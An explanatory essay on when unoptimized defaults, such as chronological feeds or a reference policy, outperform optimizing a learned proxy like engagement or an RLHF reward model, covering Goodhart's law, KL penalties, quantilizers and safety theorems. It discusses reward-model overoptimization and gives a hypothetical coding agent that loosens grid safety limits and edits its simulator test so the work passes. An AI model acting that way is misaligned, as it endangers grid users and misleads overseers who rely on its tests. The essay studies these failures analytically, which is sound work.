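# When a deliberately unoptimized default is safer than a learned objective

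## Defaults, proxies and what people want on reflection

On a social media platform, a chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Engagement ranking instead predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, share or linger over each post, and puts the most likely first. Twitter began with a chronological feed and introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016 (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*).

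Chronological and ranked feeds show the same person rather different tweets. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 users would have seen in each feed in February 2023. On average, only 2.35 of the ten appeared in both. The median tweet was 92 minutes old and had 39 likes in the chronological feeds, compared with about fifteen hours and 744 likes in the ranked feeds.

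The time-ordered feed and the ranked feed are both policies, meaning rules, possibly random, that determine what a system does in each situation. The time-ordered feed is a default, a policy that nobody tuned to the measure in question, which here is clicks. The ranked feed maximizes predicted clicks, which are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. This proxy is also a learned objective, because a model learns to predict the clicks from past behavior. The true objective is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it.

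A ranked feed uses information about the user that a chronological feed doesn't, and it often serves the user better. But a system that optimizes hard for a proxy can serve the true objective worse than a default that ignores the proxy. The same possibility comes up with lotteries, admission rules and the training of language models.

It helps to see what such a proxy looks like. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified scoring formula for a feed:

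Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Two example posts differ only in the first three terms. A friend's holiday photos have a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, for a score of 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46. An angry political post has chances of 5%, 8% and 6%, for a score of 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.89. The angry post ranks higher, although the user is six times more likely to "like" the photos. The formula includes the last three terms because no real platform ranks on engagement alone, but no term measures whether the user is glad, an hour later, to have seen the post.

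### Clicks, answers and reflective goals

A revealed preference is one that economists infer from behavior. In the simplest formal version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person finds X at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. Economists can use this method without knowing what anyone is thinking, and sometimes it is enough. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) argues that when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the choice shows a legitimate preference and the ice cream parlor should cater to it.

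Other choices are harder to interpret. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a person who counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. A week ahead, effort and benefit are both halved, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the person plans to do it. On the day, only the benefit is halved, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. The person has revealed two opposite preferences, but a click log records only the choices people make on the spot.

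The plan made a week ahead is closer to this reader's reflective goal, which is something a person endorses wanting after thinking about it, as opposed to what they do on impulse. Brown takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated first-order desires (to keep scrolling) from second-order desires (to be someone who doesn't want to keep scrolling). A more demanding definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Richard Arneson, covers the preferences one would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. But there seems to be no easy way to work out those ideal preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

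Researchers can ask people what they want. For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it when using Twitter, and users could answer no, indifferent or yes. These answers are stated preferences. They may be evidence of a reflective goal, because the question removes people from the moment of temptation and asks about a kind of thing they want in their lives. Stated preferences are also loosely related to behavior. Beshears and colleagues cite US figures in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. A record of cigarette purchases would not have shown that those smokers were failing at something they wanted. Beshears and colleagues conclude that economists can't take self-reports at face value but shouldn't ignore them, which seems right.

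A survey answer is still not the goal itself. The goal may not exist until somebody asks about it. Brown imagines a lawyer whose wish to be a painter only takes shape when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the law. The way the question is asked can then shape the answer. People may also answer without much reflection. Milli and colleagues' participants judged about twenty tweets in half an hour and answered several other questions about each one.

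People also like to look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to get around this by having 20 young adults arrange a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. (They picked participants who already showed a gap between what they said and what they engaged with, so the study can't tell anyone how common the gap is.)

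People can also be wrong about what drives their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people pairs of invented email situations and asked in which one they would rather have AI draft the email. Participants ranked urgency as their main reason, but urgency did not predict their choices, while the effort of writing the email had a good deal of predictive power. A rule that weighted four features of the emails by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly. Equal weights, the unoptimized default, predicted 58.9%, and weights learned from behavior predicted 61.3%. The gap between the first two figures is about nine choices in 750, so it is weak evidence that equal weights do better. More importantly, the study scored every rule against the choices. That is a fair test of whether people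 know what drives their choices, but it can't settle whether the choices or the rankings are closer to what they would want on reflection.

Asking users afterwards may help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, in *Long Term User Value* (2025), recommends outside surveys of users' regret as a check on whether platforms serve long-term preferences. None of this is a theory of what is good for people, and Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. But comparing a default with an optimizer may not require a full theory, because some evidence about the true objective that doesn't come from the proxy is often enough.

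### The kinds of default

Time order is one kind of default. Another is a random draw, such as a lottery for a school with too few places. A third is a fixed rule, such as accepting every loan applicant whose income is at least four times the repayment. A system can also do nothing, or keep an existing policy, such as last year's ranking formula.

Behavioral economists use "default" more narrowly, to mean what happens to a person who makes no choice, and their work is good evidence that defaults are not neutral. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for new employees in their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees had enrolled when they had to opt in, compared with between 86% and 96% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. So when people stay with a default, that is only weak evidence that they endorse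 it, whether the default is a pension plan or a chronological feed.

Chronological feeds favor the accounts that post most. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models an account's exposure in a chronological feed as proportional to its number of posts. Pisani and colleagues fitted the model to Italian political and news accounts on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and found that, under the platform's own feed, exposure grew with posting but less than proportionally. In the 1,730 pairs of feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, the news agency Reuters took 532 places in the chronological feeds and 14 in the ranked ones. Milli and colleagues say news outlets dominate the chronological feeds because these outlets post more often than ordinary accounts.

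A time-ordered feed also benefits some readers more than others. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) found that interviewees valued the social network's largely chronological order most when they checked their feeds often. A couple missed having the relevant posts pushed to the top.

The other defaults also favor some people over others. A lottery favors anyone who can enter it twice. The lender's rule favors people with steady salaries over those with savings but little income. Doing nothing benefits people who are content with the way things are, and keeping an existing policy preserves the aims of the people who built it.

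"Unoptimized" can only mean "not tuned to this proxy". Last year's ranking formula, for example, may have been tuned through many experiments on some other measure. Even a chronological feed may sort material that an optimizer has shaped. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and that writers may learn to produce what the ranking rewards. Both effects carry over into the chronological feed. If a platform has ranked by engagement for years, its chronological feed is therefore a somewhat contaminated baseline for comparison.

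### How language models acquire a learned objective

Language models are the other main example, and here the default is an existing policy. Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text as a person might have, whether or not the continuation is true or helpful.

Next, people look at pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments. It gives each answer a score, and in the standard version the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

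P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance. Finally, developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually also train the model to imitate good example answers before they use the reward model.

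The reward model's score is a learned objective, like a click prediction. It may be a better one, since the judges compared answers deliberately, but it estimates quick judgments, which are an imperfect guide to what people want on reflection. The model from before the final step is the reference policy, and developers try to keep the optimized policy close to it.

### Measuring the distance from a default

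To define "close", we can use the density ratio of an action, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose that, for some request, the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and after training the new policy gives each half the time. The density ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for the flattering answer and 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, for the plain one.

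The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it) boils these ratios down to one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the new policy. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

In the example, the divergence is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.51. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new policy sometimes does something the reference policy never does. During training, a KL penalty increases the loss in proportion to the divergence.

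KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the density ratio for one outcome is very large. If the two outcomes are now an ordinary answer and a disastrous one, and the disaster happens one time in a million under the reference policy and one time in a thousand under the new one, the density ratio of the disaster is 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, a small fraction of its value in the flattery example, because the new policy still gives an ordinary answer 999 times in a thousand.

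### Better on average, or safer

The same example separates two things people can mean when they praise a default, that it is better on average or that it is safer, in the sense of being less likely to end very badly. Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 1 under the reference policy and 2 under the new, more helpful policy, and a disaster is worth −500 under either. The reference policy then averages about 1.0 per answer and the new policy about 1.5. But the new policy is also a thousand times more likely to end in disaster, so the reference policy is safer even though it is worse on average.

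The choice depends on factors the averages leave out, above all whether anyone can recover from the disaster. The new policy is worth adopting if the 500 is a refund, but if it stands for something nobody can undo, many people would give up the half unit to avoid it.

Evidence that a method does well on average is often no evidence that it limits the risk of rare disasters, and vice versa. Experiments on feeds average over many users and posts, so a good result for a chronological feed is little evidence about rare disasters. The argument for quantilizers, which draw at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference policy's actions, is instead about limiting risk. They limit how much more likely any bad action can become than under the reference policy, and they usually give up some of the proxy score to do it.

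## Why maximizing an imperfect measure can do worse than not optimizing

Suppose somebody scores ten equally good options, and each score contains a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the option with the highest score will still look about 1.54 better than it is, because the top score usually goes to an option with a lucky error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

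The curse leads to disappointment, but it doesn't make the choice worse than the default. All ten options are equally good, so the top scorer is no worse than a random pick. If the options differ, picking by score helps. Suppose their true values vary around zero with an SD of 1, as the errors do. The top scorer then has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of half that, 1.09, while a random pick is worth zero on average.

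Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are 1 apart, the top scorer disappoints by 0.54 on average, but it is the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random draw. When they are 3 apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation. Even the people who named the curse had underestimated it.)

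Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical Bayesian analysis as the remedy, as does a similar paper discussed in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Roughly, the analyst estimates how much the options really differ and how noisy the scores are, then pulls each score toward the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, this changes the value the chooser expects but not which option scores highest.

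Unequal noise is more dangerous. If nine options are worth exactly 0 and are measured perfectly, and a tenth is worth −1 and is measured with an error SD of 10, the tenth gets the top score 46% of the time. Picking the top score therefore yields −0.46 on average, while picking at random yields −0.1. An optimizer that uses uncorrected scores will favor the options with the noisiest measurements. The Bayesian correction helps because it shrinks the noisiest scores the most, which can change the ranking.

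### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law goes back to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to group under that name: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

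In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true objective plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates won't be the best players, but they will probably be better than people drawn at random. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this kind hardly resembles the original law. The objection has some force in a comparison with a default, because noise of equal size never makes the default the better choice.

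In extremal Goodhart, pushing the proxy score high enough takes the system out of the range where the proxy and the true objective were related. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. One is that a simple formula fitted to ordinary cases leaves out terms that become important in extreme ones. Suppose that m minutes in a feed are worth m − m²/60 to a user. Five minutes are worth 4.6 and ten are worth 8.3, so an analyst who has only seen short visits would reasonably conclude that longer is better. But the value peaks at 30 minutes and falls back to zero at 60. A two-hour visit is worth −120, while never opening the app is worth zero.

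The relationship between a measure and what it stands for can also change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual relation between the reading and the damage no longer holds in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the true objective but doesn't cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and optimizing against it produces longer answers that are no better. This alone does little harm beyond wasting the reader's time, but some interventions also damage the thing they rely on. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, and builds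 so many that they slow the wind.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. There were more cobras in the end than before, so doing nothing would have been better. Defaults can be gamed too, since anyone can get more space in a chronological feed by posting more often, but a default that ignores a measure at least gives nobody a reason to fake that measure.

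Extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects can clearly make an optimizer do worse than the default, and causal ones sometimes can. *Embedded Agency* suggests that a default avoids the extremal effect because typical outputs stay in the range where the proxy was informative, while hard optimization pushes outputs outside that range.

How likely extreme scores are to mislead depends partly on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as the true value plus an error. They find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. The effect can be strong when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If true values rarely get very large and errors sometimes do, a huge score almost certainly reflects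 a huge error. If the errors are also independent of the true values, the highest-scoring option is worth about as much as one picked at random, so optimizing does neither good nor harm.

Maximizing an imperfect measure does worse than not optimizing only if the large errors fall on bad options. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which options with low true values tend to have larger errors. In one version, a random draw is worth 1 on average, while options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001. The true value falls faster in their example when the error has a lighter tail, so a heavier tail doesn't always mean more danger. They also show that when true values and errors are both normally distributed, and the true values vary more than the errors, harder selection keeps raising the true value even if the two are correlated.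 They built the bad case to show that it was possible, and they leave the question of how often real measures behave this way to empirical work.

### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026) gives a small example of the extremal kind in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A language model can answer a request in three ways, and each answer's true value is the chance that it is acceptable. The proxy is a reward model's score, which is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward in their judgments.

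| Output | Probability under the default | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The default draws an answer with the probabilities in the second column, so the average true value of its answers is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The maximizer always gives the third answer, which has the highest score (0.64) but a true value of 0.4. That is much lower than the default's average and lower than the true value of either common answer.

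Under the unoptimized default, this proxy looks excellent. Its correlation with the true value is 0.88, and it correctly ranks the two common answers, which make up 98% of what the model produces. A developer who reads twenty random answers has a 67% chance of never seeing the third one.

Moderate optimization also works well. Suppose the system draws several answers from the default and keeps the one with the highest score:

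| Answers drawn | Average true value of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.808 |
| 20 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.466 |

With a few draws, the system mainly replaces the second answer with the first. With many draws, the third answer is nearly always among them and gets selected. With nineteen or more, the system does worse than if it had ignored the scores. The average proxy score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see nothing wrong. Quantilizers and KL penalties both work by limiting how far the third answer's probability can rise above 2%.

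The example works only if the default rarely produces a particular output and the proxy greatly overrates that same output. If either condition is missing, the maximizer does fine. For instance, if the third answer scored 0.61, the maximizer would choose the first answer and get 0.9. Gans's example therefore shows that a well-correlated proxy can fail, but it isn't evidence that one usually will.

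### Measures that leave something out

One general reason to expect trouble is that measures are incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimizer's objective covers only some of the things people care about.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. This happens because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can give up a little of it and use the resources for something the proxy counts.

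That may still be a good trade, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under two conditions it must eventually become an arbitrarily bad one. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold if, as an attribute increases, further increases matter less or take more resources. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the measure can fall low enough to cause a loss that large. The result then holds whichever attributes the designer picks and however the robot searches.

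The paper's example is a social media feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The feed starts with a chronological or random ranking, and the designer's proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't go below zero. As the optimizer raises the first two and lowers the others, the total at first increases, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy is then only 10 out of a possible 14.1, so the optimizer continues until the attributes are about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than the initial 16.

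Whether optimizing does worse depends on the default. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stipulate that the chronological or random ranking starts out with high diversity and well-being. In the version with a floor at zero, the optimizer beats a default that uses people's attention badly. If the chronological feed had started at 1, 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 10, even the fully optimized feed would be an improvement. The theorem rules this out by letting an omitted attribute fall as far as necessary. The floor may be fairly high for a feed, since people can close the app, but very low for a system that controls something people can't walk away from.

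They also consider remedies, each of which involves staying near some earlier state. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes exactly where they were, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard because the designer would have to protect things that nobody has listed. The designer can also keep rewriting the proxy to cover whatever people currently care about most. This improves matters over a short enough distance, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or move faster than the designer can react. If the robot may be wasteful, the only plan safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.

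### How much information a safe proxy needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns proxies that entirely omit something people care about. A reward model trained on many judgments may reflect everything people care about, but inaccurately. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude that such a proxy would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about people's preferences for a very capable system to maximize it safely. They also conclude that, under their conditions, simple or random behavior is safer.

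In the model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every possible outcome. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on how it came about. The designer supplies a proxy reward in advance. An agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. One is the best uninformed policy, meaning the best policy the designer could choose without any information about the environment or the true reward. They call its expected true reward the contemporary value. In their example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialized neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

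In the other baseline, the agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. The primordial value is the highest expected true reward achievable this way. The robot might rearrange the world to suit a random function of its camera images, and people are unlikely to fare well in such a world. Marklund and colleagues think the contemporary value is usually far above the primordial value, and they call the difference the primordial-contemporary gap. They pick a safety threshold inside the gap and define catastrophe as an expected true reward below it.

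Their main theorem is a lower bound on the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × KL(T ‖ B)

T is the safety threshold. B is the baseline term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward at that baseline. The KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and B, respectively. Using base-2 logarithms gives the divergence in bits.

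The remaining quantity, p, measures attainability. An agent that knows its environment can bring about each outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging that probability over the environments the agent might face gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers. It is small if nobody can tell in advance which outcomes will be possible.

Marklund and colleagues first prove a toy version that shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome has a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Each is safe with probability B, independently of the others, and attainable with probability p.

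1. Let p be one in a million. Instead of deciding separately for each outcome whether it is attainable, sort all the outcomes at random into a million groups and then draw one group. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable. The probabilities are the same as before.
2. The designer writes the proxy before the draw. Whichever group comes up, the agent produces the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy is therefore only as safe as its top-ranked outcomes, one per group.
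3. If the proxy contains no information about a group, its top-ranked outcome there is safe with probability B. Raising that probability to T takes at least KL(T ‖ B) bits.
4. The rewards are independent, so information about one group is no help with another. The designer has to supply it a million times over. Doing well in some groups and badly in others doesn't save anything, because the cost in bits climbs faster and faster as the probability of safety rises.

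The bound is the loss per group times the number of groups. In effect, the designer has to plan a safe outcome for each way the world might turn out.

A more realistic example in their paper is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The proxy rewards the agent when outages are few and the software passes a simulation test. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could patch the proxy against both tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list.

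### Is the bound really prohibitive?

The theorem matters in practice only if uninformed behavior is fairly good, which Marklund and colleagues assume rather than prove. In the toy version, they assume that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. The fallen robot example makes this plausible for machines that start out switched off or incapable, but it is much less plausible for a system that is already controlling something. Sending random commands to an airplane's flight controls would probably crash it, and sending no commands might crash it too.

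In their grid example, the default is benign because of the existing human system around the agent, not only because the agent is uninformed. They equate the contemporary value with the grid as people run it today, and they note that a random agent would struggle even to get a software change accepted. That seems right, but the grid stays up because informed people run it and review the changes.

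The other issue is the size of the bound. Take an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01. The KL factor, with one term for heads and one for tails, is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That isn't prohibitive. If the designer could only answer yes-or-no comparisons, each worth at most one bit, it would take at least 2.3 million of them, which would be a large project but a feasible one. With an attainability of one in a billion the figure is 290 megabytes. (This is a lower bound, so 290 kilobytes may well not be enough. The point is only that these numbers don't rule out a safe proxy.)

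The figure also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe means an expected reward below 0.02 instead of below 0.5, a designer can be sure of one only if the proxy has less than about 700 bytes of information.

Marklund and colleagues get a much larger number because they say that specifying a single outcome of the coding agent's work, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and they multiply this by millions or billions of contingencies. By their own account, though, the KL factor scales with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description would be. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying one takes fewer than seven bits, even if describing it in full would take a terabyte. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would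 have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

One argument for numbers like that is that nearly all physically possible arrangements of matter contain no living people, so safe arrangements would be astronomically rare if the agent could produce any arrangement at all. But because those bad arrangements all lack living people, a proxy could rule out a vast number of them with very little information. The theorem doesn't allow this because it treats rewards as independent across outcomes, so learning that one lifeless world is bad gives the agent no information about the others.

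Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound is the same except that p is now the attainability of a whole cell. They argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

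The bound depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that a cell contains ten million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is more than 99.99%, so the factor of a million disappears. With the earlier threshold and baseline, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but it seems that a very capable agent could nearly always find some way to achieve a broad category of outcome such as "the grid keeps running and nobody has touched the safety limits".

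The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a safe proxy is out of reach. That conclusion also requires either that safe outcomes be extremely rare, or that attainability be far lower than one in a billion and stay very low even for broad categories of outcome. The rewards of those categories must also be nearly independent of one another. These requirements are hard to satisfy together, because safe outcomes are most plausibly rare when we count every detailed arrangement of the world separately, while independence is most plausible for a few broad categories that differ in kind.

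Two more assumptions are questionable. The theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, although people's preferences have presumably adapted to the kinds of outcome they can get. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about the environment. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest that agents should keep learning preferences while they work, for instance by asking about outcomes they are unsure of. Then the designer wouldn't need to plan for a million contingencies when only one will occur.

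None of this shows that maximizing a proxy is safe. The three-output example needs no astronomical numbers, and its maximizer still does worse than the default. Marklund and colleagues explain precisely how a default that uses no information can beat a system that uses a great deal of it, and they list the conditions under which this would happen.

### Some optimization usually helps

Marklund and colleagues' last theorem concerns an agent that optimizes only a little. The agent starts from a default, a uniform random draw among the best uninformed policies, and is penalized for moving away from it, as measured by KL divergence. A smaller penalty means more optimization pressure. They prove that however small the limit on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit, optimized with some amount of pressure, gives a higher expected true reward than the default. They call this Goldilocks'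 Law. The only substantial condition is that the policies in the default sometimes differ in how good they really are.

The proof concerns the first small step away from the default. Suppose the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small positive constant, plus independent noise. A slight increase in optimization pressure shifts probability toward policies with higher proxy scores. The noise is as likely to favor a bad policy as a good one, so its effect on the true reward cancels on average, leaving only the effect of the true-reward term. The true reward therefore rises at first, at a rate proportional to its variance among the default's policies.

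The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but it doesn't cover whatever proxy a developer has, and the gain it guarantees may be tiny. For an arbitrary proxy, the first step helps if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the default, and hurts if negatively correlated. A developer can check the correlation by drawing a sample from the default and having people judge it carefully.

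Knowing when to stop is harder. In the three-output example, the correlation under the default is 0.88, about four draws is best, and nineteen is too many. A different rare output could change these draw counts greatly while barely changing the correlation. If its probability were 0.2% instead of 2%, for example, the system could draw well over a hundred answers before it did worse than the default. A sample from the default contains little information about outputs it rarely produces, so the developer has to judge the optimized system's own outputs as optimization pressure increases.

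## What users say about chronological and engagement-ranked posts

Social media feeds are a good place to compare an optimizer with a default because the same person can judge posts from both, and the optimizer's target is fairly concrete. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking model predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering for at least two minutes. Unlike writing a reply, lingering takes no thought, and people can linger on something they would rather not have seen.

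### When more engagement means a worse feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

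In the model, each user has an impulsive side ("system 1") and a reflective side ("system 2"), and only the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. A session has two phases:

1. At first, the reflective side wants to be there. After each post there is a probability q that it wants another, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Each post brings the user a value v and costs W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else.
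2. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as each post appeals to the impulsive side. That happens with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". This phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average. The posts now bring no value and still cost W each.

Adding up the two phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

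average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all. If the second quantity is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and p is zero. The average session then lasts ten posts and is worth 5 to the user. The platform tests two changes. One makes the posts interesting for longer, raising q to about 0.93, and the average session grows to 14 posts and is worth 7. The other makes the posts more moreish, raising p to 0.8, and the average session also grows to 14 posts but is worth only 1. A platform that measures session length would record a 40% improvement for both.

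If the platform keeps increasing p, sessions reach 15 posts and their value falls to zero when p is 5/6. Any further increase makes the user quit. In the platform's data, engagement would rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

Moreish posts may also be better posts. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The best feed for the user then has a p of about 0.68, and its 12-post sessions are worth 9.7, nearly twice the original value. The feed that maximizes engagement has a p of about 0.93, and its 24-post sessions are worth nothing. As in the example with three outputs, some optimization helps, but too much destroys the gain.

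In both versions, the value to users at maximum engagement is exactly zero, because if it were any lower, their reflective side would stop opening the app. An engagement-maximizing feed can therefore eliminate all the platform's benefit, but it can't leave people worse off than if they had never joined. This assumes that users correctly predict how an average visit will go, which seems optimistic, since people sometimes open an app for a minute and stay for an hour.

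The model shows that session length alone can't establish which feed is better, so the platform needs other evidence, which it could get by asking users. The model doesn't imply that a chronological feed is better, because time order might produce dull posts or moreish ones.

### What 806 Twitter users answered

Milli and colleagues collected pairs of feeds in February 2023. A browser extension copied each participant's ranked feed while hiding the page from view, and the researchers downloaded the chronological feed at the same moment. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

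The table gives the main results. Participants rated emotions from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (4). They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown, scored as −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes". The last column expresses the difference in standard deviations (SD), which mostly reflect how much chronological feeds varied between participants.

| Outcome | Chronological | Ranked | Difference |
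|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 SD |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 SD |

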